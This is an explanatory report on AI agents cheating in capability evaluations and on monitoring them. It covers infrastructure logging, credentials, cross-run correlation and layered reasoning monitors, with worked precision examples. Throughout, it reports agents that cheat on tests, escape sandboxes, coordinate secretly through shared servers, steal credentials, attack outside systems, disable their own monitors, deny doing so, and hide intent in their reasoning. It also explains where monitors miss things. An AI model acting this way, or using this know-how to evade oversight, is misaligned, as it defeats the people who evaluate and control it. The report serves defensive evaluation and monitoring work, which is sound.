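An unmonitored test doesn't necessarily measure ability more accurately, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the error can be. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

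METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would be used to grade it. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
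|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take a person 16 hours each. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model therefore falls short of a 16-hour horizon by the first count but reaches it by the other two. Once a model appears to succeed at most of the longest tasks in a test, the evaluator has to extrapolate to tasks longer than any in the test.

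Dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

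METR has to recognise cheating attempts before it can mark them as failures or leave them out. An evaluator who never looked for cheating would have counted every cheat as a success, arrived at an estimate of more than 270 hours, and had no particular reason to suspect cheating. One who caught half of the cheats would have reported a figure in between.

AISI's July study suggests the problem is widespread. AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations and examined the cyber evaluations in detail. It defined cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent takes to reach its goal by an unintended route. AISI used a language model as a monitor to review the reasoning and actions in each run and label both the whole run and individual actions. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples found by hand. Because the monitor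 can still miss cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI's study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers.

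Asking a model whether it cheated was not a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often did not mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that counted as cheating. An evaluator who kept only the final answers, or only the reasoning, would have missed much of what AISI's monitor found in the actions.

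AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them. This is reassuring about those results if the reviewers could recognise every kind of cheating. Manual review takes time, however, and AISI warns that pressure to test new models quickly may leave evaluators unable to do it.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes how researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search the centre's old transcripts for cheating that produced a correct result. On Cybench, a set of security exercises, agents reached a solution by cheating in at least 0.3% of transcripts, typically by looking up the answer online. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents copied newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of transcripts and disabled the checks in another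 0.2%. The figure was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where agents crashed a server when they were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in it.

These percentages are much lower than GPT-5.4's 14.1%, but AISI counted attempts while CAISI counted successes, and they tested different models on different tasks. Even a small share can matter. If a model appeared to solve 20% of the tasks in a test and 4.8 percentage points of that came from cheating, nearly a quarter of its score would be false.

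The search for cheating can also uncover a security problem. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The agent wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. A monitor that checked only whether the score was valid would have had to flag the same action.

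## Monitoring networks, credentials and shared services

Infrastructure logs record what an agent's commands did to machines, accounts and networks, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. They produced the first internal alarms at OpenAI and AISI in the summer of 2026. But each log covers only one layer of the system, and cyber tests fill these logs with activity that would alarm a security team in any other setting.

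| Layer | What its log contains | Ordinary during a test | Reasons for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic and name lookups | Source, destination, time, volume, names looked up | Package downloads; tool sites if the test allows internet access | Any outside connection from a closed test; repeated refusals; large uploads |
| Identities and credentials | Who logged in, from which machine, with what rights | One short-lived login per run, used to read packages | A new administrator; a login that outlives its run or appears on a second machine |
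| Shared services | Files read, written and listed; fetches from outside | Many reads of well-known packages | Files written by runs; new plugins; fetches from unlisted addresses |
| Hosts and containers | Processes, file access, changes of privilege | Exploits, crashes and administrator rights inside the target | A process outside its container; a sensor that goes silent |
| Control plane (the software that creates machines and networks) | Requests to create, change or delete a resource | Batches of identical sandboxes from the scheduler | Any request from an account that belongs to a sandbox or package server |

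In a cyber test, an action's target is a better basis for alerts than its technique. Suppose 300 runs scan their assigned network and two scan the network around it. Alerting on every scan produces 302 alerts, of which only two matter. Alerting only on scans outside a run's assigned addresses produces just those two. This narrower rule requires a list of permitted addresses for each run, which the harness can write when the run starts.

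### Outgoing traffic and name lookups

In a closed environment, blocked connections are an early signal because no task should need outside access. OpenAI's rebuilt package server rejected three outside requests on 6 July, 35 hours before agents reached the internet through it.

Traffic logs are less useful once some outside traffic is legitimate, because encryption usually hides a connection's content and the destination may be only a relay. OpenAI found that its agents had passed some requests through a public web-testing service and a screenshot service, so a list of destinations would have shown those two services and not the systems behind them. Regular contact can stand out even when the destination looks harmless. On Hugging Face's servers, for example, the agents' control script fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds.

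Name lookups need their own log. Before software connects to a named machine, it gets the address from a name server through a system called DNS, and that server may forward the query to outside servers. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration in September to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The monitoring system the article describes examines a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool calls, so this case supports monitoring the agent more than it supports monitoring DNS.

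Checking the names of fictional targets before a run can keep an agent from attacking a real site. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI evaluation, run with the outside firm Irregular, in which a fictional target's name matched a real domain. The environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, and the model exploited the real site. Evaluators can look up every invented name in public DNS, or use names that end in ".test", which nobody can register.

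### Indirect egress

An environment has indirect egress if it has no internet connection but the agent can make an internet-connected service send requests, as with the package server in the bug-fixing example. OpenAI's technical report also lists cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible routes.

Evaluators can find these routes before a run by treating the environment as a graph. They start with the sandbox, add every system it can contact, then add every system that those systems can contact or cause to act, and repeat until there are no new systems to add. If the graph includes the public internet, the environment isn't closed, and the evaluators have to cut, restrict or log each route that leads there.

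For example, a sandbox with no internet connection of its own might still have three indirect routes to the internet. It can reach a package server that downloads from public registries and a name server that forwards unknown names to outside servers. It can also write to a results folder, and a reporting program later opens those files and loads any web images they link to.

The route through the reporting program is easy to miss because it opens only after the agent has finished writing. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* argues that the security boundary must include "every system that can receive, trust, or act on the agent's output". The author's research team had presented seven sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox.

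For high-risk tests, evaluators should assume that the agent can take over any service it can contact, and list everything that the service's machine could reach. A list of what each service is designed to do would miss routes opened by a flaw, as in OpenAI's package server. The longer list also gives engineers a reason to place a firewall around the package server as well as the sandbox.

Network diagrams may not match the actual network, so staff also need to test the list of routes. They can send a harmless request from inside the sandbox along each route to a server they own and check whether it arrives. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published on 7 July 2026, describes using AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. A search for mistakes may not report a connection that staff opened on purpose, such as the one in AISI's July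 test, so the list should include intended connections too.

### Identities and credentials

OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to prevent "insufficient attribution", which means being unable to tell which agent did something, but it gave many research workloads the same login for the package server. If 1,000 runs share a login, any of them could have produced a given entry in the server's log. Network addresses and times may narrow the list, but containers reuse addresses, and a gateway can make all their traffic appear to come from one address.

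A common way to protect credentials is to have a proxy outside the sandbox attach the password to each request, so the agent never sees it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that if the proxy uses a single shared credential, all agents look identical in the logs. He recommends that the proxy first verify which agent is calling and then obtain a short-lived credential for that call. If the agent is doing a task for an employee, the request should identify both the agent and the employee.

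Credentials should also expire when the run ends. Thakker points out that a short-lived token offers little protection if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new ones. A flaw in this kind of exchange gave OpenAI's agents administrator rights in June. On 9 July, after the clean-up, the rebuilt server issued access tokens that were valid for one year and anonymous, which made them even harder to trace than a shared login.

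Separate identities don't stop an agent from using someone else's valid credential. The login then looks legitimate, and the only clue may be unusual activity on the account. OpenAI's alert of 19 July, for example, came when the monitoring tool flagged identity-related requests that a package server's accounts don't normally make.

Three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published guidance in mid-October on incidents in training and evaluation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the guidance lists model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but omits identity. OpenAI's experience supports the objection, because identity activity triggered the alert that finally led it to stop the runs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did address identity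 in its interim advice of 20 August, recommending a distinct identity for each agent and short-lived credentials where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### Shared services

During a test, a package server's logs should be very regular, with thousands of reads and hardly any changes by users. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. There is normally no reason to create an administrator account during a test, so the first one would have justified an alert.

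File writes are harder to judge because the server saves a copy of each newly fetched package, and that copy looks like a write caused by the run. The log therefore has to show whether the server saved a file from a public registry or a run uploaded it. It also has to cover folders, because in July the agents wrote their messages in folder names.

A download can look normal in the logs even when the file has been replaced. Beginning on 9 July, one agent got the package server to store a container image (a template for starting containers) under the name of a trusted image. The name in the log would not have revealed the swap, but comparing the stored file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with the original's would have. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had used the false image.

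An agent with administrator rights on a server may be able to edit the server's logs. As soon as each log entry is written, the server should send it to a separate machine that the agent's accounts cannot access.

### Hosts and the control plane

In many cyber tests, the agent is supposed to take control of a machine, so an alert for new administrator rights is useful only if the sensor can distinguish the target from the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends running the sandbox in a virtual machine so that it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system. This also makes the boundary clearer for sensors, because a process that the sandbox starts on the host has crossed it.

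AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of containers. An evaluator could run such tests with the host sensors on and count how many escapes raise an alert. An agent that controls the host may be able to switch the sensors off, so a sensor that stops reporting during a run should also raise an alert.

The control plane gives the clearest signals, because agents under test should have no reason to use it. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers, and may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet. An agent that can do this has already passed several other boundaries, so any alert would come late. There may be no alert at all if the agent uses the scheduler's account, which routinely creates machines. Checking each new machine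 against the list of scheduled runs would catch that case, since the agent's machine would match no run.

### Correlation across runs

Suppose two agents have unrelated tasks and share a package server, which keeps a separate login for each run.

| Time | Run | Action on the shared server |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | R-114 | Writes "note-7" (212 bytes) |
| 10:40 | R-131 | Lists the folder and reads "note-7" |
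| 10:52 | R-131 | Writes "reply-7" (48 kilobytes) |
| 11:15 | R-114 | Reads "reply-7" |
| 11:16 | R-114 | Asks the server to fetch a file from an unlisted address |

In R-114's log, the agent saves a small file and later opens another. In R-131's log, the agent reads a small file and saves a larger one. Judging from either log alone, the agent could be keeping notes for itself. A reviewer has to merge the logs and trace the files to see that R-114's agent made a request and R-131's agent answered it.

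A simple rule can do this automatically by linking run *i* to a different run *j* if *j* read a file that *i* had written, unless the file is an unmodified public package. The example has one link at 10:40 and a second, in the other direction, at 11:15. An alert on the first link would come 36 minutes before the request to the unlisted address. Waiting for a two-way exchange would produce fewer false alarms, but the alert would come only one minute before the request.

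If both runs use the same login, every row in the table has the same name in the second column. The condition that *i* and *j* differ is then never met, so the rule matches nothing. OpenAI's message board developed under these conditions in May and June.

The rule takes little compute even with many runs, because the program reads the log once and records which run last wrote each file. It doesn't need to compare the 719,400 possible pairs among 1,200 runs. With separate identities and folder names included, an alert on five linked runs would probably have fired within the first hours of the main July board, about two days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

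Linked runs can happen at different times and use different models. On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its access tokens. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found the key material and related code in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in, and used them to regain administrator rights. Clearing shared storage between tests would have removed the material. A rule that correlated only runs in progress would have missed the connection.

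AISI had less evidence because its agents left accounts and instructions for one another on GitHub. AISI's network logs could show that two runs had visited GitHub, which was normal in that test, but GitHub held the records of what they read there. In such cases, evaluators need the transcripts to link the runs.

Correlation also depends on how long logs are kept. According to TechRadar, Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Logs kept for 90 days would have covered the first case, but not the second or the January intrusion that Anthropic found in August.

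Each run should also leave a record of its configuration. Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same issue in one evaluation scenario, and SC Media argues that a customer should be able to find out later whether its own tests were affected. That requires knowing which version of the environment each run used, who approved it and what had changed.

### How late the first alarms came

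| First alarm (2026) | What it revealed | Time since earlier activity | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port sweep, 27 June | An ExploitGym evaluation was using the package server to reach other machines | About 32 days after agents first reached the internet through the server | Agents had administrator rights on the server |
| Service outage, 4–5 July | Unauthorised administrator, repositories and plugins | 8 to 9 days after agents gained those rights | Agents could run commands on the server |
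| Unusual identity calls, 19 July | The package server's accounts were acting outside their usual role | More than 11 days after agents regained internet access | The attack on Hugging Face had begun and ended |
| Tor traffic, 28 July | Data was leaving an AISI test machine by an unusual route | About 3 days after the first unsanctioned action | An agent had submitted malicious code and tried to deceive real people |

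All four alarms reacted to side effects of the agents' activity. The outage alert depended on how much traffic the agents produced, and a smaller group could have kept the same rights without overloading the server. Chance also played a part at AISI, where the alarm depended partly on an outside company's defences. AISI explains that the agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub.

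Rules written for the package server would probably have raised an alarm much sooner. An alert on files uploaded by test accounts could have fired on 20 April, 68 days before the port sweep. Another rule could have caught an agent on 12 June, when it got the server to send a request to the server's own internal interface, which a normal package download would not require. These rules are easy to write in hindsight, and nobody has published how many false alarms they would have raised. But OpenAI describes the April file as the first known case of its kind, which suggests such uploads were rare.

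No infrastructure alarm is known to have gone off inside Anthropic during its incidents. Evaluators can't rely on outsiders to notice such activity, because two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed it either. The NCSC advises operators to make an agent's traffic easy to trace back to them, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. An evaluator could do this by registering the test network's public addresses with a working security contact, so that outsiders who do notice something can tell whom to call.

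### Changes at OpenAI and AISI

OpenAI responded by initially blocking all outgoing traffic from its research containers, moving the containers into small virtual machines, and removing the package server from that environment. Its longer-term plan, published in August, applies network limits both at the sandbox and around the whole cluster, so that if one fails, the other still applies.

The same plan calls for a common baseline of monitoring that covers identity, network and control-plane activity in all research environments, with additional host sensors to look for privilege changes and other anomalies. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that no legitimate job should touch. A typical example is a fake password in a configuration file. Tripwires produce few false alarms, but in a capture-the-flag test they must be clearly outside the exercise, or an agent may reasonably mistake one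 for its target.

Automated probes will regularly check whether OpenAI's controls still work. An hourly probe would find a broken network rule after half an hour on average, while Anthropic's misconfigured partner environments went unnoticed for months. Much of the plan was still in progress in August, and the technical report gives no completion dates. The DNS failure in September happened after OpenAI announced these changes, so its network boundary still had at least one gap.

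By 18 November, the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that frontier models should train with no live internet access, and describes perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. As a test, teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to get online, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. Testing for contact between agents is the most relevant to the July incident, because a sandbox can block the internet and still let agents talk to one another.

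AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised before resuming the evaluations: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC.

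AISI calls this work a first phase, and it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluation activity. Real-time monitoring is probably the largest improvement, since the July agents had about three days before an alarm stopped them. Whether it would catch a similar attack depends on the rules, because a GitHub visit that was normal in July would look unusual only if the new controls define which sites each run may use.

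### Separate credentials and data for staging

Staging environments need fewer special rules than cyber tests, because agents in staging have no reason to attack anything. The main weakness of staging is leftover access to production. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, repeatedly found agents with no limits on outgoing traffic and passwords in plain text. A copied configuration can bring both problems into staging.

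Staging is safest with a separate set of accounts that production systems reject. Engineers can confirm that production rejects them by trying every staging credential there. Production should also raise an alert on any request from staging's network addresses. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber tests, recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. These measures suit staging equally well.

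An agent that has to work on real infrastructure can be allowed to propose changes without being allowed to apply them. In Thakker's example, an agent prepares a change and runs a preview, and the change then goes through the same review as an engineer's. The agent at Replit could change the live database without any such check.

Test data also needs to be separate from production data, because a copy of the customer database exposes the same people as the original, usually with fewer guardrails. Invented records avoid this, but they may lack the odd cases that cause real bugs, such as very long names or accounts with missing dates. Engineers have to add those on purpose. If each invented customer has an email address at a domain the company owns, any message the agent sends them by mistake arrives in the company's own inbox, where it can raise an alert.

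## Monitoring agents' actions and reasoning

Infrastructure logs can show that a run contacted a forbidden address, but seldom why. The transcript often shows the reason, but it is far too long for people to read in time. In Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026), the developer Brian Kuan says the July intrusion at Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Reading one action a minute without a break would take about twelve days. Programs and models therefore do most of the reading, and people review the few cases that remain.

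### One run through a monitoring pipeline

In a hypothetical run, an agent has to break into a test web server and read a hidden flag. The harness immediately sends each part of the transcript to a separate, append-only log server that the agent can't access.

Two incidents at OpenAI illustrate the need for this separation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for the security team on 3 October while it was fixing a testing system. Its instructions had forbidden messages on the workplace chat app, which it took as permission to do so. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents were overzealous or tend to evade monitoring. In either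 case, evaluators can keep the recorder where agents can't change it.

The log can also make later edits visible. Kuan's software, halo-record, adds to each entry a hash (a kind of checksum) of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. But a person who controls the whole log can delete a day's entries and recompute all the later hashes. To expose this, an outside party has to store the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. If that party counted 9,000 entries at noon and the log has 8,200 an hour later, at least 800 are missing. Halo-record runs inside the agent's software, so an agent might remove it, but the outside count would then stop rising.

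Before the run, the evaluator writes down what the agent is allowed to do. It may connect to the target's address, use the login issued to the run, and download from the package server. The written scope also forbids the agent from contacting other runs or people and from changing the scorer. A simple program can check whether an address is allowed. A language model has to judge less clear cases, such as whether a file is the agent's own notes or a message to another agent.

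The monitor then scores each action and the sequence it belongs to. In this invented example, scores run from 0 to 100 and anything above 70 goes to a second reviewer.

| Step | What the agent does | Score for the action | Score for the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tries a known flaw on the target and fails | 5 | 5 |
| 212 | Reads a backup on the target that contains a password | 15 | 20 |
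| 230 | Logs in to the package server | 20 | 60 |
| 231 | Downloads a file that another run uploaded | 25 | 80 |
| 260 | Reports that it found the flag on the target | 5 | 95 |

No single action scores above 25, but together they show that the agent used a password it had found, took the answer from another run and misreported the answer's source. A rule that compared the login used at step 230 with the one issued to the run would have caught this even sooner, so simple checks like this should run first.

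The second reviewer receives the full transcript, the scope and the package server's log. It has to find out, for example, whether the evaluator planted the password as part of the exercise. If not, the system alerts a person and cites the steps that support the finding.

### What to look for

AISI grouped its agents' unsanctioned actions in July into four patterns, from the supply-chain attempt to coordination between agents, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. OpenAI's monitors look for a broader set of behaviours, including deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. In a cyber test, most of these would appear as one of the following, each of which has a harmless counterpart:

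- Unauthorised access, when an agent enters a system outside its scope. A mistyped address can produce a similar first attempt.
- Use of found credentials. Many exercises plant passwords for the agent to find, so the monitor needs a list of them.
- Contact with other runs or with people outside the test. Reading a public code repository may be ordinary research.
- Tampering with scores or records, such as changing the scorer or editing old messages. An agent that repairs a broken test script may touch the same files.
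- Destructive acts, such as deleting data or stopping a service. Crashing the target may be a normal side effect of an exploit.

The agent's reasoning can help distinguish the two, and sometimes reveals a plan before the agent carries it out. It is weaker evidence of innocence, because agents in several of the summer's incidents wrote that real systems were simulated.

### Review before, during and after

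| | Before an action | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds, while the agent waits | Minutes to about half an hour after the action | Hours to months |
| Cost | One model call per reviewed action, plus a slower run | Repeated reading of a growing transcript | One reading of each transcript |
| What it can prevent | The action itself | Later steps of a long attack | Repetition in future runs |

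Reviewing all 3,000 actions of a long run, at five seconds each, would add more than four hours. Reviewing only the 120 actions that need elevated permissions would cut the delay to ten minutes. The choice of which actions to review matters, because an agent can also do harm with ordinary permissions.

Monitoring during the run works best against slow attacks. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters, so an alert after half an hour would have left time to intervene. The same delay might have been too long for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Evaluators should therefore review actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing software, writing to a stranger or deleting data, before the agent takes them.

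A search after the run can't prevent harm the agent has already caused, but it can use knowledge that nobody had at the time, as Anthropic's searches did. The cases it finds become test examples for live monitors.

### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents and long-running models

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its employees' coding sessions and flag actions that departed from the user's intent or broke internal policies. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real session triggered the highest-level alert.

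That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one. A low number can mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed much of what they did. As a check, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is more reassuring if employees reported many cases. If they had reported ten, a monitor that misses up to 26% of such cases could still plausibly have caught them all. Employees also report only what they notice, so the check is little evidence of how well the monitor catches well-hidden misbehaviour.

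This monitor examined sessions after the agent had acted. OpenAI hoped that a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand.

Longer sessions created a different problem. OpenAI paused a long-running model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, until it could monitor whole sequences of actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution, because models that try to get around restrictions will become better at it. OpenAI partly agrees, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

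NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises a larger, four-layer system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. The probes pass on everything they flag, along with a random 5% of the rest. Employees' coding sessions and training runs for frontier models skip the probes and go straight to the second layer.

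OpenAI has a reviewer model read the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. For workloads that skip the probes, this happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, probably because one turn of a long-running agent can last for hours. OpenAI explains that the reviewer sees the same context the agent had when it acted. Without that context, the reviewer could mistake a permitted action for a violation.

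If the reviewer flags something, an investigator agent can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive workloads, a final automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes designs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that, like OpenAI's, start with the check that uses the least compute. In these designs, probes pass suspicious exchanges to a language model. They are meant to detect misuse by users, so their results don't show how well probes detect a misbehaving agent. OpenAI is still studying whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, which is one reason for the random 5%.

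For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model has tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

### Two claims about the July attack

OpenAI claims that its auto-review tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run it tested from the July attack. The company calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many runs it tested or how it chose them.

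Catching most dangerous actions could be enough to stop an attack. If auto-review catches 60% of them and an attack needs ten, the chance that all ten get through is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. This assumes that misses are independent. If auto-review regularly misses one kind of action, and the agent can carry out its attack using only that kind, the attack could succeed nearly every time.

A recording also can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. In the real runs, each dangerous action took effect, and the next action built on it. A block at the first step might have ended the attack, or the agent might have found a route that auto-review did not flag. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely tried to get around auto-review's refusals, which is some reason for optimism, but that model was the minor participant in July.

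The other claim, from August, is that OpenAI's new reasoning monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. In October the company replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, and according to BusinessToday, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

These times are hard to reconcile with the first internet access in OpenAI's timeline. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed its secrets at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that first access would have come about 76 hours before the disclosure. Thirty hours before the disclosure was 22:38 on 9 July, which fits the second escape that OpenAI dates to that night. The half hour may therefore run from the later escape, in which case agents could have been on the internet for almost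 two days before the alert. OpenAI's wording also allows for an earlier alert, and publishing the alert's timestamp would show when it came.

Even an alert on the evening of 9 July would have been useful, because the agents had not yet found the 14 Hugging Face credentials. The larger weakness in both claims is hindsight. OpenAI's reviewers knew which runs were bad and what had happened in them, and OpenAI says it used this knowledge to improve its searches of old transcripts for the same kinds of behaviour. It doesn't say whether it tuned the replayed monitors in the same way, but it expanded them after the incident and partly because of it, so they would be expected to recognise that attack.

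A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings first and then use incidents its developers had not studied, mixed with many ordinary runs. Nobody has published an independent check of either claim. AISI may be able to do one, since its *Updates on AISI's work* includes a July 2026 post on stress-testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

The best evidence in the monitor's favour is that it flagged the DNS escape in September within 15 minutes, without being directed to it. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment. But one success doesn't show how many similar events the monitor missed.

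### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that is usually right about each run can still produce mostly false alerts if harmful runs are rare. Take 100,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful runs, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 90 true alerts and 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is:

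90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

At 15 minutes per alert, staff would spend about 272 hours to find 90 harmful runs and would miss 10. The same monitor would look much better on a recording of a known attack, because a larger share of the runs would be harmful. If 10,000 of the 100,000 runs were harmful, its precision would be 91%.

A second reviewer can remove many of the false alerts. If it reads only flagged runs, keeps 90% of the true alerts and clears 95% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and about 50 false ones remain, a precision of 62%. The staff's reading time falls to 33 hours, but missed harmful runs rise from 10 to 19.

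This improvement depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If both are copies of one model with the same instructions, whatever misled the first will often mislead the second. The table assumes that such a reviewer clears only half of the false alerts. It also includes a setup in which two monitors each read every run and either can raise an alert.

| Arrangement | Harmful runs flagged | False alerts | Precision | Harmful runs missed |
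|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 10 |
| Second reviewer with independent errors | 81 | 50 | 62% | 19 |
| Second reviewer that shares many errors | 81 | 500 | 14% | 19 |
| Two monitors with independent errors | 99 | 1,988 | 4.7% | 1 |
| Two monitors with identical errors | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 10 |

Two independent monitors miss only one harmful run but roughly double the false alerts. Running two identical monitors doubles the cost without improving the results. A sensible design would use two different monitors to catch more harmful runs, then a different reviewer to clear the false alerts.

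OpenAI's monitors have some of this variety. According to a reply in the online discussion *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, several monitors, including older models, read each session. The reply addressed a worry that a monitor might collude with the agent it watches, but using different monitors also helps against the monitors' honest mistakes. CAISI's tool for finding cheating takes a related approach, which NIST describes. Several reviewer models each give a confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool reports a case if the average is at least 5. The reviewers also receive information about the intended solution, which helps them recognise an unintended one. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's error but can't correct an error they all share.

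Reading a random sample of unflagged runs helps measure what the first monitor misses. In the example, a 5% sample contains about 4,900 runs and has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10 harmful runs that the monitor missed. The sample would rarely catch a particular harmful run, so it is mainly useful for estimating the miss rate over many months.

Giving a monitor better information can help as much as adding another model. If a precise scope cut the single monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, its precision would rise from 8.3% to 47%.

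### The limits of reasoning as evidence

Reasoning monitors work only while models write down what they intend. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI found that models often stated their intent, in phrases such as "Let's hack", before cheating on a coding task. It also found that penalising such thoughts in training did not stop most of the cheating and taught the models to hide their intent.

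For example, 20 out of 100 training attempts might succeed by cheating, with the plan to cheat appearing in the model's reasoning in 15 of those 20. A grader that can read the reasoning withholds the reward from the 15 but rewards the other five. Training then strengthens cheating without a stated plan, and a monitor that used to detect 15 of the 20 cases detects fewer.

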